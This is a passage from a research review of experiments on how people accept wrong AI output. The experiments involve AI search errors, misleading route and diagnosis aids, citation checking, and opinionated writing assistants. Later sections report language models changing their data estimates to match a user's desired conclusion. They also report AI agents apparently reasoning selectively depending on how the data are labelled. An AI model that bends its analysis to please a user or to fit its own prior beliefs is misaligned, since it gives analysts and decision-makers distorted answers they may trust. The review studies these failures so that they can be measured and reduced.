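Two of the questions were trick questions. One asked which other nations had taken part in the US strike, and the correct answer was none. The other asked for signs of a conventional explosion without a release of poison gas, and the articles contained none. The AI search answered both incorrectly because it always found some passage that seemed to fit. These evidence errors occurred during a realistic task, and each came with a citation. Nitzl and colleagues do not report how many soldiers repeated them.

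The errors in the tags were easier to see. Three soldiers had planned to use the tags to find relevant articles but gave up because the tool made errors such as labelling people as places. Anyone who reads a general's name under "places" can see the mistake without opening the article. Readers have no such clue when a fluent sentence names the wrong country, so the errors that made the soldiers give up on the tags may have been among the least dangerous.

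Earlier versions of the tool paraphrased the articles and added material from the model's training data, so the designers had deepCOM shorten texts mainly by deleting parts of sentences. Deletion avoids invented facts, but it leaves more out, and deleting a word like "reportedly" can make a claim read as a fact. The experiment did not record what the summaries omitted or whether anyone noticed. In a survey afterwards, the soldiers rated the summaries 4.2 out of 5 for use in military analysis, compared with 3.4 for the search and 3.1 for the tags.

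### A wrong figure in a search answer

In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) recorded what people did when an AI search was wrong. The participants, 90 online workers in the United States, were choosing a delivery vehicle. The search tool ran on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022 that is now outdated.

In each of five tasks, participants compared two sports utility vehicles and picked the one with more cargo space for its length. The instructions defined cargo space as the space with the rear seats folded down. Some participants had an ordinary search engine and 51 had the AI search. The fifth task included a Toyota 4Runner, for which the AI tended to report the cargo space with the seats up, making the roomier vehicle look smaller.

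| | AI search | Ordinary search |
|---|---|---|
| Time per task | 1.6 minutes | 3.4 minutes |
| Correct on the four routine tasks | 95% | 92% |
| Correct on the fifth task | 47% | 93% |

The error rate on the fifth task was 53% with AI and 7% without it. The 27 AI users who chose the wrong vehicle had received a wrong figure, and none of them asked about it again, although it was abnormally small for such a large car. The 47% who chose correctly had not caught the mistake either, but had received correct figures, often because they had worded the question differently or split it into several queries. Afterwards, AI users and users of ordinary search rated their results equally reliable.

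These figures allow a rough estimate of how often such a tool could be wrong before it did more harm than good. Let *e* be the share of tasks that resemble the fifth one. The two kinds of search are equally accurate when

95.3(1 − *e*) + 47*e* = 92.3(1 − *e*) + 93*e*

This gives *e* = 3/49, or about 6%. If more than one task in 16 were of this kind, the AI users would make more wrong choices overall, while working twice as fast and noticing nothing unusual. The threshold is uncertain because the three-point advantage on routine tasks could be due to chance. The figure is also less useful now that there are newer models, but the method would work for any tool an agency wanted to test.

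Ordinary search has the advantage of showing several sources on one page, so a figure that differs from the others can stand out. The car buyers with AI search saw only one number. In the rocket study, too, the analyst who rejected the false account of the Ariane failure had seen two accounts that disagreed.

### Colouring the doubtful numbers

In a second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues tested a warning. They used GPT-3, an even older model, because its output included the probability of each word or number it produced. The tool highlighted a measurement in red if its probability was 50% or less. One version also highlighted the more probable measurements in green. The 120 participants did three tasks, and the error was in the last one.

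On the last task, 26% of participants chose correctly without colours, compared with 53% with red alone and 58% with red and green. All three groups rated the tool similarly reliable, so the colours seem to have prompted doubt about particular numbers without making people distrust the tool as a whole.

Detection is easiest to see among the people who typed in the whole question at once. The 19 who saw no colours all received a wrong answer on the last task, and only two asked a meaningful follow-up question. Among those who saw colours, 15 of 31 followed up on the last task, compared with 5 of 24 on the task before, when the answer was right. The colour warning raised the rate of checking several times over, but about half of those who saw it still did not check.

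The set-up favoured the warning in two ways. First, the model was likely to be both wrong and unsure on the last task, so the red marks fell where they were needed. A false number to which the model assigned a high probability would have appeared in green. Second, the researchers had given the tool the correct measurements for every query except the first one on the last task, so anyone who asked again would get the right answer. A real tool may repeat its mistake when an analyst asks again. Colours also cannot mark evidence that the tool leaves out, because there is no text to colour.

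### How often people look at the source

A citation should help with such errors, because it lets the reader check the answer against a source outside the tool. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, measured how often people follow citations. In March 2024 they asked 303 online participants to put ten questions of their own to a chatbot and rate their trust in each answer. Some participants saw no citations, some one per answer and some five. For part of the group, the citations were random web addresses taken from other people's questions.

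Participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the citations were random. They trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones, and answers with five citations no more than answers with one.

Of the 1,976 answers that carried a citation, participants checked 193, or 9.8%. The researchers counted any use of the mouse to inspect a citation as a check, including pointing at it to see the web address, so participants may have read the source for even fewer answers. Of the participants who saw citations, 42% checked at least one, but most of them did so only occasionally.

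Participants gave lower trust ratings to the answers they checked. This correlation could mean that they checked because they already had doubts, which is how Ding and colleagues interpret it, or that what they saw disappointed them. If doubt comes first, citations will mostly help analysts catch errors in answers that already look wrong, and analysts will miss false items that agree with their frame.

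In this experiment, the chatbot wrote its answers first, and the researchers then searched the web for pages that matched them. Even the relevant citations were therefore not the source of the answers, though they could support them. An analyst who mistakes such a page for the source may count it as evidence, even though the tool found it only because it matched the answer.

The participants were members of the public who asked whatever they liked, and nothing depended on the answers. Analysts who must cite sources in a finished report have more reason to open them. The soldiers in Munich had to name a source for every answer, but Nitzl and colleagues do not report how often the soldiers read the full article before naming it.

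### Wrong advice about an aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave participants a way to check false advice on the spot. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. A guide showed which wing taper, wingtip shape and tail shape to look for. After five practice rounds, participants had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. They then received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. In some rounds they received no advice. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right and whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing.

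People with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to change their answers after AI advice. Their chance of doing so was 25%, compared with about 20% for people with the least background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overrate what they know. The advice was often right, so changing an answer was not always a mistake, and these figures measure deference rather than error. People who had done well during practice changed their answers less often.

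The researchers scripted the advice, so newer models do not make the experiment obsolete. However, the participants took part in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and their habits may have changed since then.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the test in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They counted errors only in the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer.

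| | Public | West Point cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice rounds | 52% | 77% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of all AI trials analysed | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of trials with wrong advice (adjusted estimate) | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The last row is the better measure of susceptibility, because the 9.0% and 3.9% include trials in which the advice was correct and could not mislead anyone, though it probably still understates the effect. Wrong advice can only mislead people who were right to begin with, and the number of trials suggests that the analysis also included people whose own wrong answer matched the advice. With 702 people, five easier rounds and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, the public sample should have had about 1,560 AI trials, close to the 1,592 in the analysis.

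The practice scores allow a rough correction. If 52% of the public's initial answers were right, wrong advice overturned about 35% of those correct answers (18.2 ÷ 0.52). The figure for the cadets would be about 11%. The same problem affects the finding that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, because many of those people may have already agreed with the advice and had nothing to change.

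The cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public, even after the researchers adjusted for the cadets' greater knowledge of AI and skill at the task. Kahn and colleagues think military training may explain the difference but say they cannot prove it. The cadets also changed their answers more often when the adviser was well tested (8.5% of the time) than when it was still in testing (4.6%), while the public hardly distinguished between the two. Neither group treated AI very differently from a human analyst, so at least for this kind of task, the earlier findings about human reports may apply to machine output better than one might expect.

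Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors of this kind with constantly accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. The car buyers also had four mostly trouble-free tasks before the one that went wrong. A tool that rarely errs gives analysts fewer errors to catch, but they may catch a smaller share of them.

### False items and missing items

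The experiments that included wrong AI output produced very different rates of acceptance.

| Study and group | False item | How often it passed |
|---|---|---|
| Spatharioti and colleagues, AI search | Wrong cargo space | 27 of 27 people |
| Same, older model, no colours | Wrong cargo space | 17 of 19 people did not follow up |
| Same, with colours | Doubtful figures highlighted | 16 of 31 people did not follow up |
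| Kahn and colleagues, public | Wrong aircraft identification | 18% of trials with wrong advice |
| Same, cadets | Wrong aircraft identification | 8% of trials with wrong advice |

In the aircraft task, people studied the picture themselves and had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice. The car buyers had no figure of their own when the AI supplied one. This difference fits the data/frame model's account of how doubt begins. The experiments differ in too many other ways to prove the point, including the participants, the stakes and the time available. But an analyst who reads an AI summary of an unfamiliar subject is in much the same position as the car buyers.

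None of these experiments measured how often analysts or anyone else notice left-out evidence. Kahn and colleagues explain that theirs could not because participants gave only one answer in the rounds without advice, so the researchers could not see whether getting no advice made them less careful. They recommend that later studies test this.

The closest evidence comes from people working without AI. Neither the analysts in the rocket study nor Blair and Maron's legal searchers realised how much they had missed. This makes it plausible that people detect omissions less often than false items, but we can't derive a rate for AI summaries from it. None of the 27 car buyers caught the false figure, so the detection rate for omissions could not be lower than theirs.

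Analysts may also have less incentive to look for omissions than for false statements. Kahn and colleagues note that people tend to blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the results are the same. An analyst who never saw a missing report may not seem to have made a mistake, whereas repeating a false statement is a visible one.

Measuring the effect of left-out evidence takes one more comparison than measuring the effect of false items, because people also overlook things in full documents. In the example of the small republic whose army may or may not support its president, suppose 100 analysts read all the provincial news, and 60 of them mention the notice cancelling leave at the garrison. Another 100 start from an AI digest that omits the notice but links to the full articles, and 15 mention it. In the digest group, 85% missed the notice, but 40% would probably have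 missed it anyway, so the digest accounts for 45 percentage points. Researchers could then plant a false item of similar importance in the same digest and compare the share of analysts it misleads with those 45 points.

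## Experiments in which AI supplies the interpretation

In the digest example, the analysts still had to work out what the news meant. Other tools also supply the interpretation, by naming the likely explanation, recommending a decision or drafting the conclusion. A wrong answer of this kind is a frame error. The experiments on how people respond to such errors bear mainly on three work stages: fitting evidence to the frame, questioning and comparing frames, and writing up.

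To test fairly whether a wrong interpretation is harder to resist than false evidence, an experiment has to keep the tool's accuracy the same and change only what it supplies. Otherwise, the number of errors that analysts accept also depends on how many the tool makes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one tool extracts figures and gets 2 in 100 wrong, while another proposes explanations and gets 20 in 100 wrong. If analysts accept 90% of the wrong figures and 40% of the wrong explanations, then for every 100 outputs from each tool they accept 1.8 wrong figures and 8 wrong explanations, even though they are more likely to reject a wrong explanation than a wrong figure.

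### A suggested route around a storm

In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) studied how computer suggestions affected 30 airline pilots, who had flown an average of 9,300 hours for commercial airlines. In each of four simulated cases, an aircraft had just taken off with bad weather ahead, and the pilot had to decide what the aircraft should do.

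Ten pilots used each of three versions of a planning system. In the first, they sketched routes on a map, and the computer worked out the fuel, altitudes and arrival time. The second version could also find the shortest route within limits the pilot set for turbulence and rain. The third had the same functions but displayed a suggested route as soon as the case opened.

In the first case, all 30 pilots went north of the storm. Nine of the ten pilots in each group with a route finder took the computer's route, but only two of the sketching pilots chose it. Six of the sketching pilots stayed farther from the storm. All these routes were reasonable, so the case shows that the computer influenced the pilots' choices but not that it led them into error.

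Layton and colleagues traced the difference to how the pilots worked. Those who sketched had to build the route one leg at a time, which made them zoom in on the point where they could turn south, near the storm's forecast position. While zoomed in, they began to ask what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Most of the others looked at a finished route on a map of the whole country. "That looks like about what I would have in mind," said one pilot, who accepted the route without working out another.

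Something similar could happen to the analyst who is judging whether an army will support its president. If he builds a timeline of troop movements from individual cables, he may notice that one date rests on a rumour. He has less reason to check that date if a tool gives him the finished timeline.

The third case tested a known weakness of the computer, which treated weather forecasts as certain. For a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, it suggested an eastern route between two severe thunderstorms that might grow together. One of the ten sketching pilots chose this route, as did three of the ten who could ask for a route and four of the ten who saw the suggestion at the start. Layton and colleagues report no significance test for these figures. Chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as that between the first and last groups about 30% of the time.

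The pilots' reasoning is more informative than the count. Nine of the ten who saw the suggestion at the start also worked out a very different route in detail, more than in either of the other groups. Several of them then found moderate turbulence late in the western route, rejected it for that reason, and accepted the suggestion because they had no other option in mind. They gave no sign of considering what would happen if the storms beside the suggested route grew. One said afterwards that he preferred the western route.

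Layton and colleagues therefore consider "overreliance" too shallow an explanation. These pilots accepted the suggestion only after comparing it with an alternative, but they compared the two on the wrong grounds.

The suggestion made no clear difference in the fourth case, which had few sensible routes. Layton and colleagues think the small number of options may be why. If so, suggestions should matter more for open questions, such as what a general is planning, than for questions with two or three obvious answers.

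*Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* (Smith, 1997) reported results for 30 pilots and 27 airline dispatchers. When the computer made a suggestion early in a person's own evaluation, it influenced both how that person assessed the situation and which solution they preferred. The pilots were apparently the same 30, so only the dispatchers add new evidence.

### Diagnoses and recommendations

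Research on automation often compares systems that present information with systems that recommend a decision. In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (2001), Sarter and Schroeder had 27 pilots fly 20 simulated approaches during which ice formed on the aircraft. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that showed whether the ice was on the wings or the tail, and nine had a command display that also showed how to respond.

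Accurate information from either display helped pilots. When the information was wrong, pilots with either display did worse than those with no aid, even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted the display. Performance suffered most with the command display and in unfamiliar icing conditions. Sarter and Schroeder varied accuracy within both display groups, so a difference in the displays' error rates does not explain the result.

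*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes a study by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman of military command decisions, in which wrong advice reduced accuracy most when the aid named a single best decision.

Sarter and Schroeder's experiment shows that a recommended action can make a wrong diagnosis more harmful. It does not compare a wrong diagnosis with false data, so this research is less relevant to the choice between evidence and interpretation than it first appears. "Ice on the tail" is already a diagnosis, which in intelligence work corresponds to a judgment that the army is preparing a coup. The command corresponds to advice to evacuate the embassy, which is usually the client's decision.

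### A wrong diagnosis after 18 correct ones

Manzey and colleagues measured how many people accept a wrong diagnosis. They trained 56 engineering students to run the simulated life-support system of a space capsule and to identify nine possible faults in its oxygen and nitrogen supply. Fourteen students then worked without help, and the other 42, in three groups of 14, had an aid that diagnosed each fault. The aid gave the first group only the diagnosis. For the second group it also listed the necessary actions, and for the third it carried them out once the student approved. The students could check every diagnosis by opening the relevant readings, and the researchers had explicitly warned them to.

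The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong.

| Group | Accepted or made a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|
| No aid | 1 of 14 (7%) |
| Diagnosis only | 6 of 14 (43%) |
| Diagnosis and list of actions | 7 of 14 (50%) |
| Diagnosis, list and automatic action | 5 of 14 (36%) |

The first row shows that the fault was not especially hard to identify. The three groups with an aid did not differ significantly, although a moderate difference could go undetected in groups this small. In this task, the diagnosis seems to have caused the harm, and also recommending an action had no measurable further effect. The pilots in the icing study had to act within moments, which may be why commands mattered more there.

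Of the 18 students who accepted the aid's wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. The other 24 students with an aid caught the error. Even if all 24 had also opened every necessary reading, 11 of the 35 students who saw all the contrary data still accepted the diagnosis, so the share was at least 31%.

The time the students spent on each reading helps explain this. Those who caught the error slowed down when the readings contradicted the aid, while those who missed it moved on as quickly as they had when the aid was right. After a second experiment, Manzey and colleagues distinguished three ways people follow wrong advice: they don't open the contrary evidence, they open it but discount it, or they look at it without taking it in. Discounting resembles a knowledge shield. In the third case, the person never notices a conflict, so the frame doesn't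 change. An agency that logged whether analysts opened the sources behind an AI judgment would still record this third case as a check.

The share of participants who accepted a wrong diagnosis varied widely between experiments. It averaged 43% across the three groups, but was 21% and 75% in two earlier experiments with the same kind of task. In those earlier experiments, participants who had never seen the aid fail checked it less carefully. In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, failures affected people's behaviour more strongly than a run of successes did.

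### The lumberjack effect and its critics

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the broader claim that the more of a task an automated system takes over, the better people perform while it works and the worse they perform when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

Their evidence is a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. Few reported standard effect sizes, so the team ranked the systems in each experiment from least to most automated and correlated the ranks with performance. A correlation of +1 would mean that performance always rose with automation, and −1 that it always fell.

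| Measure | Average rank correlation with more automation |
|---|---|
| Performance while the system worked | +0.51 |
| Performance after the system broke down | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 |

These figures measure how consistent the trend was across experiments, not how much performance people lost. In the six experiments that compared aids for analysing information with aids for choosing an action, the first two correlations were stronger, at +0.68 and −0.90. They are limited evidence that the danger begins when a system starts recommending decisions, because the −0.90 comes from only two experiments. In one of these, the space capsule study, students' control of the capsule after losing the aid worsened only in the group whose aid had carried out the actions. It improved both for students whose aid had only recommended actions and for those who had received only diagnoses.

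The breakdown figures also concern a different problem from frame errors. In those tests the system stopped working and people had to take over, so they knew they no longer had its help. An analyst who receives a wrong explanation from a working tool gets no such warning. The meta-analysis counted following wrong advice as a sign of poor situation awareness, meaning a person's grasp of what is happening. It combined this with other measures, such as questionnaires, so the −0.29 does not measure acceptance of wrong advice alone.

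Because only three of the 18 experiments used experts, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. The crews carried out realistic procedures with different amounts of automated support. Situation awareness was better when there was more automation, and the expected loss of performance after a failure did not appear.

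Wickens and colleagues reply that a valve in the plant failed, not the support system, and that good support should help a crew deal with a broken valve. They also object that the awareness measure tested crews on which readings were important, not on what the readings currently showed, and that the crews' own ratings did fit the lumberjack effect. They accept that the question remains open for complex real work.

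The objection about the valve is decisive for intelligence analysis. The nuclear crews dealt with a real problem using a tool that was right, so the experiment did not test what happens when the tool is wrong about the world, as it is when an analyst faces a frame error.

### Seeing the AI's answer first or second

In the flight-planning study, the pilots who saw a suggestion at once also used a different system from those who sketched. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) isolated the effect of timing. In this study, 19 veterinary radiologists examined X-rays of 40 dogs and decided which of 33 findings were present in each image. An AI tool also judged whether each finding was present and gave a confidence score.

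One group saw the AI's verdicts together with the X-ray. The other group recorded provisional answers first, then saw the same verdicts and could change their answers. Because both groups saw the same verdicts, the AI's accuracy cannot explain any difference between them.

The radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's verdict rarely changed their answer when it disagreed. They agreed with it less often whether it was right or wrong, so they adopted fewer of its mistakes but also benefited less from its corrections. Timing made very little difference for critical or life-threatening findings. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists overall, but seeing its verdicts immediately improved their diagnoses only marginally, because they also adopted its mistakes.

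Answering first took no extra time, but it made radiologists less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. If analysts behaved the same way, writing down a view first might make them less dependent on the tool but also less likely to consult the people who could correct them.

Fogliato and colleagues counted a finding as present if at least half of 10 to 13 other radiologists had reported it. They chose images on which those radiologists disagreed, so some of the AI's "mistakes" may be defensible readings. In one earlier experiment with laypeople, answering first reduced reliance on wrong advice. Another found a marginal gain in accuracy, and a third found no difference.

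A simple calculation shows why timing can change agreement a great deal and accuracy very little. A finding is either present or absent, so whenever a radiologist and the AI would disagree, exactly one of them is right. Let *p* be the share of these disagreements in which the AI is right. Suppose that seeing the verdict at once leads the radiologist to adopt it in an additional share *d* of disagreements, regardless of who is right. The net gain in correct answers is

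*dp* − *d*(1 − *p*) = *d*(2*p* − 1)

If *p* is 0.6 and *d* is 0.2, the gain is 0.04, or four more correct answers per 100 disagreements. If *p* is 0.5, there is no gain, and below 0.5 there is a loss.

An intelligence question usually has more than two possible answers, so the analyst and the tool can disagree and both be wrong. The gain is then *d* times the difference between the share of disagreements in which the tool is right and the share in which the analyst is right. Nobody knows either share for a new question about a foreign army.

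### Writing with an opinionated assistant

A language model can supply an interpretation a few words at a time, inside the user's own sentence. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote without help, and the others had an assistant based on GPT-3. When a writer paused for three quarters of a second, the assistant began to suggest a continuation, which the writer could accept word by word.

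The researchers added a hidden instruction to the participants' text, telling the model to argue that social media is good for society in one group and bad for society in another. A separate panel of 500 people then judged the opinions in the finished texts, and the participants answered a survey about their own views.

The side the assistant argued for affected both what people wrote and how they answered the survey. The two assistants differed only in that side, so having help cannot by itself explain a difference between the groups that used them. Jakesch and colleagues also avoided asking the main survey question immediately after the writing task, to make participants less likely to give the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

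The question has no correct answer, so the experiment measures influence rather than acceptance of errors. The researchers also made the assistants strongly one-sided and chose a topic on which few people have entrenched views. An analyst with ten years on an account may be harder to influence.

The result still matters for the writing-up stage, where the CIA wants AI to draft key judgments. If a draft can change the analyst's opinion as well as the text, rereading it is a weaker safeguard, because the analyst may be checking the draft against an opinion it has already influenced.

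### Good advice and wider choices

Working without suggestions can also lead to worse decisions. In Layton and colleagues' second case, four of the ten sketching pilots went south of a storm into headwinds, which used about 3% more fuel and took eight minutes longer. Only one of the 20 pilots with a route finder did the same. Three of the sketching pilots had not looked at the wind map, which they needed to see the problem. In the San Antonio case, one sketching pilot went east around the entire storm and used 24% more fuel than a better route required. The radiologists who answered first also passed up useful corrections, since the AI was more accurate than they were on average.

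A suggestion does not always narrow the search. In the San Antonio case, the pilots who received one at the start explored different kinds of route more often than the other groups, perhaps because they were looking for something better. They still chose the poor route at least as often. Considering more alternatives did not help them, or the anaesthesia trainees who moved from one diagnosis to the next, without a good test of each.

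Layton and colleagues proposed that the computer should offer the best route of each kind, such as one north and one south of the storm. The pilot would then have to look at the weather to choose between them. They did not test this, and they warned that pilots might fixate on the routes offered and miss a better one.

The proposal depends on alternatives that differ in kind. Three routes north of the storm would not have prompted a pilot to consider a route to the south. Likewise, three versions of an army coup would keep the analyst thinking only about coups.

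### Wrong interpretations compared with false evidence

Three of the comparisons hold the AI's accuracy constant.

| Study | What differed between groups | Same AI accuracy? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layton and colleagues | No suggestion, on request, or at once | No, suggestions varied with the pilot's limits | 1, 3 and 4 of 10 chose the poor route |
| Sarter and Schroeder | Diagnosis alone or with a command | Yes | Larger loss with commands |
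| Manzey and colleagues | Diagnosis alone, with actions listed, or with actions carried out | Yes | 6, 7 and 5 of 14 accepted the error |
| Fogliato and colleagues | AI verdict at once or after a first answer | Yes | More agreement when shown at once |
| Jakesch and colleagues | Assistant argued one side or the other | No correct answer | Texts and opinions shifted |
| Jamieson and Skraaning | Amount of procedural support | The support system did not fail | No loss found |

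None of these experiments compares false evidence with a wrong interpretation from equally accurate tools. The results of separate experiments even weigh against the idea that wrong interpretations are harder to resist than false evidence. All 27 car buyers who received a false figure from an AI search accepted it, while 43% of the students accepted the wrong diagnosis. But the students had hours of training and could see the readings, whereas the car buyers had only the AI's number. Access to independent evidence probably explains more of this gap than the type of error does.

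The students' behaviour does suggest that checking works less well against a wrong interpretation. The chance that an error passes is

1 − (chance of checking × chance that the check reveals it)

Someone who looks up a false figure and finds the right one will usually notice the difference, although one analyst in the rocket study read a correct account without noticing that it contradicted his own. Of the 35 students who opened all the readings, at most 24 (69%) could have recognised that the diagnosis was wrong. If a check reveals a false figure 95% of the time and a wrong interpretation 69% of the time, and half of all analysts check, then 53% of false figures and 66% of wrong interpretations go undetected. If every analyst checks, 5% of false figures and 31% of wrong interpretations still go undetected.

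Requiring analysts to open the sources would therefore remove most false figures but leave many wrong interpretations. The 69% comes from students reading instruments that each gave a definite value. Intelligence reports often fit several explanations, so opening them may expose a wrong interpretation even less often.

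## Tests of whether AI models repeat the frame in the question

The students in the space capsule study could check the wrong diagnosis against instruments that did not depend on anyone's opinion. An analyst who checks an interpretation by asking an AI model may have no such independent check, because the question can already contain the interpretation. Suppose the analyst of the small republic suspects that junior officers are planning a coup and asks a model what evidence points to one. The model answers within that frame, and the analyst treats the answer as support from a second source, although the idea was his own.

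Several teams have tested the model's part in this loop without human users. Their results apply mainly to setting the question, fitting evidence to the frame, and questioning and comparing frames.

### Telling the model what to find

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user. Most earlier studies stated a belief and counted how often the model endorsed it. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (Allen and Peterson, 2026) tested a less obvious form, in which the user states a goal and the model has to analyse data.

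The test data were five years of invented prices for 50 hospitals, 18 of which merged with others. After the mergers, prices rose by 7% to 10% in three of six departments and stayed the same in the other three. The average rise across all departments gradually reached 4.17% by the end, so a competent analysis of the whole period would find a rise of about 2%.

Allen and Peterson gave fourteen models from four companies the data and one of three requests. The neutral request was to determine whether hospitals raise prices after a merger. The other two began "I want to show that hospitals raise prices" or "I want to show that hospitals did not raise prices". The pair ran most combinations 30 times, then repeated everything with the data relabelled as shop revenue, for 2,160 answers.

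Asking for no increase strongly lowered the estimates of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4. Asking for an increase generally raised the better models' estimates. Allen and Peterson measured the first effect as

compliance = (neutral estimate − estimate under pressure) ÷ neutral estimate

A model whose estimate fell from 2% to 0.5% would have a compliance of 0.75. The models that were most accurate on neutral requests tended to have the highest compliance. Allen and Peterson suggest that a model that can find more ways to analyse the data also has more ways to reach the answer the user wants.

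One objection is that a person who writes "I want to show" may be asking for an advocate's case. Allen and Peterson reply that a model can present its findings favourably without changing the estimate. Analysts will rarely state a desired conclusion so bluntly, but milder wording can have a similar effect. In the Munich experiment, when a question asked for signs of a conventional explosion, the AI search returned some, although the articles contained none. Allen and Peterson tested only formal data analysis with a known answer and do not claim the same trade-off for less structured judgments.

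### The same numbers about a different subject

The user need not express a preference. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, Yang (2026) tested four AI agents, which are models that write and run their own analyses. Yang kept the numbers the same and changed only the subject the numbers described.

Yang first measured the agents' prior beliefs by having them compare pairs of claims. All four rated alcohol as a more likely cause of throat cancer than COVID-19 vaccination, fraud as more likely in Venezuela's 2024 election than in the US one, and Turkey as more likely to succeed against Cyprus than China against Taiwan. The agents then analysed invented data on all three subjects in 1,800 runs.

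The military task is the closest to intelligence work. Each agent had 843 records from historical cases, expert assessments and simulations, and had to decide whether the attacker was more likely than not to succeed. The true probability was 58%. The agents generally gave higher estimates when the countries were labeled Turkey and Cyprus than when they were labeled China and Taiwan.

The differences were largest in the medical task, where the data contained a real harmful effect. Three agents found harm far more often when the label was alcohol than when it was vaccination. Yang also ran a version with no real effect, so every "yes" was a mistake.

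| Agent | Real harm: gap between alcohol and vaccine | No harm: wrong "yes" for vaccine | No harm: wrong "yes" for unnamed exposure | No harm: wrong "yes" for alcohol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84 points | 0% | 12% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 70 points | 2% | 26% | 46% |
| GLM-5.2 | 88 points | 18% | 52% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | 26% | 40% | 32% |

GPT-5.6 Sol was the most consistent agent under different labels, but it still wrongly found harm in about a third of the runs with no real effect, so consistency does not guarantee accuracy. Its consistency does suggest that capable models need not be easy to sway, and Yang takes it as a sign that better design could reduce the problem.

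The agents' commands show how some of them reached the expected answer. The data made it easy to adjust, mistakenly, for doctor's visits and medication recorded after the exposure. This mistake hid the real harm in one version and made a harmless exposure look harmful in the other. When the harm was real, GLM-5.2 made the mistake in 72% of vaccine runs and 40% of alcohol runs. When there was no harm, it did so in none of the vaccine runs and 20% of the alcohol runs. A fixed belief about how vaccines or alcohol work would have favoured the same analysis in both versions. Yang therefore sees the difference as suggestive evidence of motivated reasoning, meaning the selective use of evidence to protect a conclusion.

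Relying on prior knowledge can be sensible, as Yang accepts. A doctor, for example, should want strong evidence before concluding that a vaccine causes cancer. But an analyst may wrongly think the model's answer reflects only the data. If he already holds the prior belief that shaped the answer, he counts it twice, much as the analyst with three summaries counted one agent's report three times.

The effect sizes would not carry over to ordinary work, because Yang built the data so that different reasonable choices led to different conclusions. Labels probably matter less when the evidence points clearly one way.

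### How much an agreeing answer is worth

An invented example shows how much an analyst can learn from a neutral question, which gives a baseline for judging a slanted one. The analyst starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that officers are preparing a coup. Asked a neutral question, the model answers "yes" 80% of the time if there is a coup plot and 20% of the time if there isn't. A "yes" is therefore four times as likely if there is a plot, so it raises the probability from 50% to 80%.

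Now suppose the question asks the model to show that a coup is coming, and the model answers "yes" 95% of the time if there is a plot and 75% of the time if there is none. A "yes" then raises the probability of a plot from 50% to only 56%. An analyst who ignores the effect of his wording will still believe it is 80%.

A "no" to the slanted question would still be good evidence. It is five times as likely if there is no plot as if there is one, so it lowers the probability of a plot to 17%.

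### Second opinions from other models

Several models offer independent checks only if they tend to make different mistakes. Let *e* be each model's error rate on yes-or-no questions and ρ the correlation between their errors, where 0 means that a mistake by one gives no clue about the other and 1 means that they are always wrong together. The chance that both are wrong is

*e*² + ρ*e*(1 − *e*)

For two models that are each wrong 20% of the time, this gives:

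| Error correlation | Both wrong | Models agree | Wrong when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 68% | 6% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 76% | 11% |
| 0.7 | 15% | 90% | 17% |

As the correlation rises, the models agree more often and their agreement is worth less.

Yang did not measure error correlation, but it can be roughly estimated from the results. If half the questions carry the vaccine label and half the alcohol label, and runs are otherwise independent, the correlations between Claude, Gemini and GLM are about 0.6 to 0.75 in the version with real harm and about 0.2 to 0.3 in the version without. These figures are high partly because Yang chose labels on which the models held similar beliefs. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate is roughly zero when the harm was real, because the label did not change its conclusions. A second model is most useful when it does not share the first one's assumptions,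 but an analyst will seldom know in advance whether it does.

A majority vote would have produced more wrong answers, because voting filters out occasional errors but makes an error more frequent if the model already makes it in most runs. In the vaccine runs with real harm, GLM-5.2 was wrong 88% of the time. Under the same assumption of independent runs, the majority of five attempts would be wrong about 99% of the time. A vote among Claude, Gemini and GLM would be wrong at least 91% of the time, even though they come from three different companies.

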